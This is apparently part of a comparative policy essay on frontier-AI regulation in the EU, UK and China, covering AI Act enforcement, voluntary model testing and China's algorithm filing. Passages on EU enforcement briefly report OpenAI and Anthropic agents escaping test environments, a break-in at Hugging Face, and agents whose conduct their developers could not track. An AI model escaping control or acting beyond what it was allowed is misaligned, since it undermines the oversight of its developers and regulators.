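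Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the act covers developers based outside the EU. However, an American company whose model was withdrawn from the European market could still serve Americans, and a developer can avoid the rules by launching elsewhere. In July 2024 Meta said it would keep its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU because European regulation was too unpredictable. The Commission therefore has more control over whether a model is available in Europe than over whether it is developed.

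The AI Office exercises most of these powers but is not an independent agency. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) explains that the act defines the office as a function of the Commission. Politicians who also have to negotiate with Washington over trade would therefore decide whether to recall an American model. Critics in the United States raise a similar concern about CAISSI's staff reporting to the White House, so the risk of political influence over testing and enforcement evidently exists with or without a single elected president leading the executive.

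National authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems. If OpenAI builds a chatbot on its own model, the AI Office generally supervises both. If another company builds a recruitment tool on that model, a national authority supervises the tool. Member states had until August 2025 to name their authorities, but by March 2026 the Commission had listed contact points for only 8 of the 27, according to Marcelin. The delay matters less for frontier models, because only the Commission can enforce the rules on them. Member states have much less room than American states to add their own safety duties, since the act sets common rules for the whole market.

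#### Court review

The EU's courts can review every decision the Commission takes under the act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the company its preliminary findings and a chance to respond. If the company appeals, judges can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

A lawsuit does not suspend the Commission's decision unless the judges order a suspension, and they seldom do so for financial loss alone. The main case can take years. Google challenged a 2017 competition decision and lost its final appeal in 2024. A developer whose model the Commission had withdrawn would probably negotiate, much as Anthropic did in June.

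#### Enforcement since August 2026

In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Some concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Arab 48 reports in *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) that the recipients included Chinese companies. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Answering them is nonetheless mandatory, because Article 91 says that a developer "shall" supply what the Commission asks for.

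When asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents on 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that the Commission had not publicly mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents before.

The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details in the autumn, most recently on 6 November. Both companies had reported incidents. But according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and still lacked an overall picture. She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, which makes a legal right to information less useful.

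The companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. Officially, the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the replies. Nearly five months after the break-in at Hugging Face, it had not restricted any model or fined any developer over the incidents.

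The Commission may also have to defend its authority over models that a company is still testing. The act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers think this exemption covers the escaped agents. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. The Commission could also argue that the companies failed to assess risks during internal research, as Bloomberg's sources suggest. If the courts reject both arguments, the Commission will have strong powers over released models but little say over how developers use unreleased ones internally.

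Campaigners and some members of Parliament want the Commission to use the full range of its powers. In an open letter, they also warn that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, so the EU needs to be able to check those claims (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission's "first tool of choice" is technical dialogue with developers, but it may turn to its formal powers when dialogue is not enough (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*).

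### The United Kingdom

British ministers normally lead the majority party in the House of Commons, and Commons rules give government business priority at most sittings. The House of Lords can delay most bills by about a year but cannot block them, and courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament.

A determined government can therefore get new powers quickly. In April 2025 ministers feared that British Steel's Chinese owner would shut the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe. They recalled Parliament on a Saturday, and by that evening they had a statute letting them direct the company to keep the furnaces running, which President Truman did not have when he seized the US steel mills in 1952.

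Ministers have not used this control to regulate frontier models. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and the party won 411 of the 650 seats in the Commons. With that majority, opposition parties could not have voted down a bill there, but the government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. The *Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed legislation partly because they wanted to align with the Trump administration.

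Other members of Parliament can introduce bills, but the government decides whether most of them get enough time for debate. In May 2024 the Lords passed a bill by Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, that would have created an AI regulator. It lapsed in the Commons when Parliament closed for the general election. He introduced it again in 2025, but without the government's support it had little chance of becoming law.

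#### Testing by agreement

The AI Security Institute, the British counterpart of CAISI, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Developers let it test models by agreement. It cannot compel them to provide access or delay a release, and it does not describe itself as a regulator.

Developers have voluntarily let the institute examine several leading models before release, including versions of Claude in 2024. Its budget is much larger than CAISI's, which helps it hire testers whose advice developers find useful. Companies may also show more of their work to researchers who cannot punish them. But companies decide when the testers get access. Google told *TIME* in 2025 that it had given the institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model.

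Other British regulators have narrower powers. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine online services that fail to deal properly with illegal content and can ask a court to block them. Ministers can stop a foreign takeover of an AI company on national security grounds. These powers would not obviously let anyone stop a model's release on the grounds that it is good at hacking.

On 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The committee, which has members from both Houses, can take evidence and criticise ministers publicly, but it cannot make them introduce a bill. Its report may still matter if enough of the government's supporters in Parliament agree with it, because ministers need their votes on other matters.

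The courts have had little to review, as with Trump's voluntary testing framework. A judge can overturn a minister's decision that exceeds the powers Parliament granted, but an institute that only makes agreements and gives advice rarely makes decisions a judge could overturn.

### China

China comes closest to requiring permission for a release. Rules in force since August 2023 cover companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). In practice, these requirements cover the main public chatbots.

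In China, a company normally applies to the cyberspace office in its province, which examines the documents and tests the model before the national office makes a decision. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies must prepare at least 2,000 test questions. When they sample 1,000 answers, at least 90 per cent must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of questions that it should not answer.

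Officials call the procedure a filing, not a licence. Under Chinese administrative law, an agency cannot create a licence through its own rules. The CAC's procedure still works much like one, because a company that launches before completing it risks an order to suspend its service. American officials similarly relied on practical control that went beyond their formal authority when they asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6.

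The procedure has delayed releases, though it is not a general barrier to new products. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, after the authorities approved it. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed the national filing.

A frontier model could pass it and still pose the risks that worried American officials in June. The 2024 standard concentrates on political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of people's rights, so a model that was very good at finding software flaws could pass. The 2023 rules regulate services inside China and do not clearly cover a company that publishes a model's weights for foreigners to download, as DeepSeek and other Chinese developers have done many times.

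#### Agencies and party bodies

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is both a government regulator and the office of a Communist Party commission on cyberspace that Xi Jinping chairs. This gives it more influence than an ordinary regulator, but it shares authority over AI with other bodies.

| Body | Main interest in frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration | Public services, online content and data |
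| National Development and Reform Commission | Investment, computing infrastructure and economic growth |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | The technology industry and its standards |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research and ethics reviews |
| Ministry of Public Security | Cybercrime and policing |
| Ministry of Commerce | Exports of technology |

In *Policy Making in China* (1988), Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg found that ministries and provinces of equal rank could not give one another binding orders, so they had to bargain until they agreed or a superior settled the matter. The Party has become more centralised under Xi, but government bodies still have different incentives. The CAC has more reason to worry about a chatbot's political answers than about a startup's costs, while the industry ministry and provincial governments want Chinese AI companies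 to succeed.

The history of the 2023 rules fits this account. The CAC published a draft in April under its own name. It covered research as well as public services, required companies to guarantee the accuracy of their training data, and gave them three months to retrain a model that had produced prohibited content. Chinese scholars and companies criticised the draft openly. Seven agencies, including the development commission and the ministries for industry and science, issued the final version in July. They exempted research that does not provide services to the public, asked companies to take effective measures to improve their training data instead of guaranteeing its accuracy, and dropped the three-month deadline.

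Bargaining among the agencies probably contributed to these changes, but the agencies did not publish their discussions. The public criticism or the leadership's worries about a weak economy might explain much of the difference.

China also lacks a comprehensive AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, included a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not in its 2025 plan. Party leaders can usually get a law passed when they want one, so the omission suggests that they had not agreed on the law's content or that they preferred to keep changing agency rules as the technology developed.

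A Chinese company can ask a higher authority to reconsider an agency's decision, or sue the agency. But the courts answer to the Party, and a developer needs the CAC's goodwill for its next filing. No leading Chinese developer is known to have challenged the CAC publicly over a model, whereas Anthropic sued the Pentagon.

### Which American features depend on separated powers

Britain is the clearest evidence that legislation can stall even where powers are not separated. Its government promised a frontier AI law and had a large majority, but still relied on voluntary testing. The EU's experience suggests that a system with many veto players can regulate frontier models. The European Parliament and a qualified majority of member governments agreed on binding rules, although they did so in 2023 and 2024, before models like Mythos had made AI security so urgent.

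Commerce's use of an old export law looks more distinctively American. British ministers could probably have obtained a new power within days, as they did at Scunthorpe, and the Commission already has an explicit power to ask a provider to withdraw a model. But Congress did not refuse Trump a law on frontier releases. His party controlled both chambers in June 2026, and he opposed mandatory licensing, so the lack of a law reflected his preferences at least as much as any obstruction by Congress.

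Separated powers also seem to be only part of the reason the June order came so quickly. Commerce could act within hours because the export law exempts it from much of the procedure other agencies must follow. The Commission has to work through requests, evaluations and hearings, and has taken months. Either legislature could change this without changing its constitution, for example by giving the Commission an emergency power or requiring Commerce to hold a hearing.

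Independent courts make a clearer difference. American judges could stop officials from punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and European judges could overturn a recall. A Chinese developer in a similar dispute would have much less reason to expect a court to rule against the government. British judges can also overrule ministers, so courts can be independent without the full American system.

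Three cases are too few to isolate the effect of a constitution, especially when most leading developers are American. Officials in Washington have jurisdiction over those companies' headquarters, staff and model weights, while the Commission can mainly control access to the European market. Britain is home to Google DeepMind, but DeepMind's parent company is American. British ministers may also have avoided legislation because they wanted investment and early access to models. China has leading developers of its own, but it differs from the United States in so many other ways that comparing the two countries is weak evidence about the effect of separated powers alone.

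American policy has also varied widely under the same Constitution, from Biden's reporting duty to its repeal and then the June order against Anthropic.
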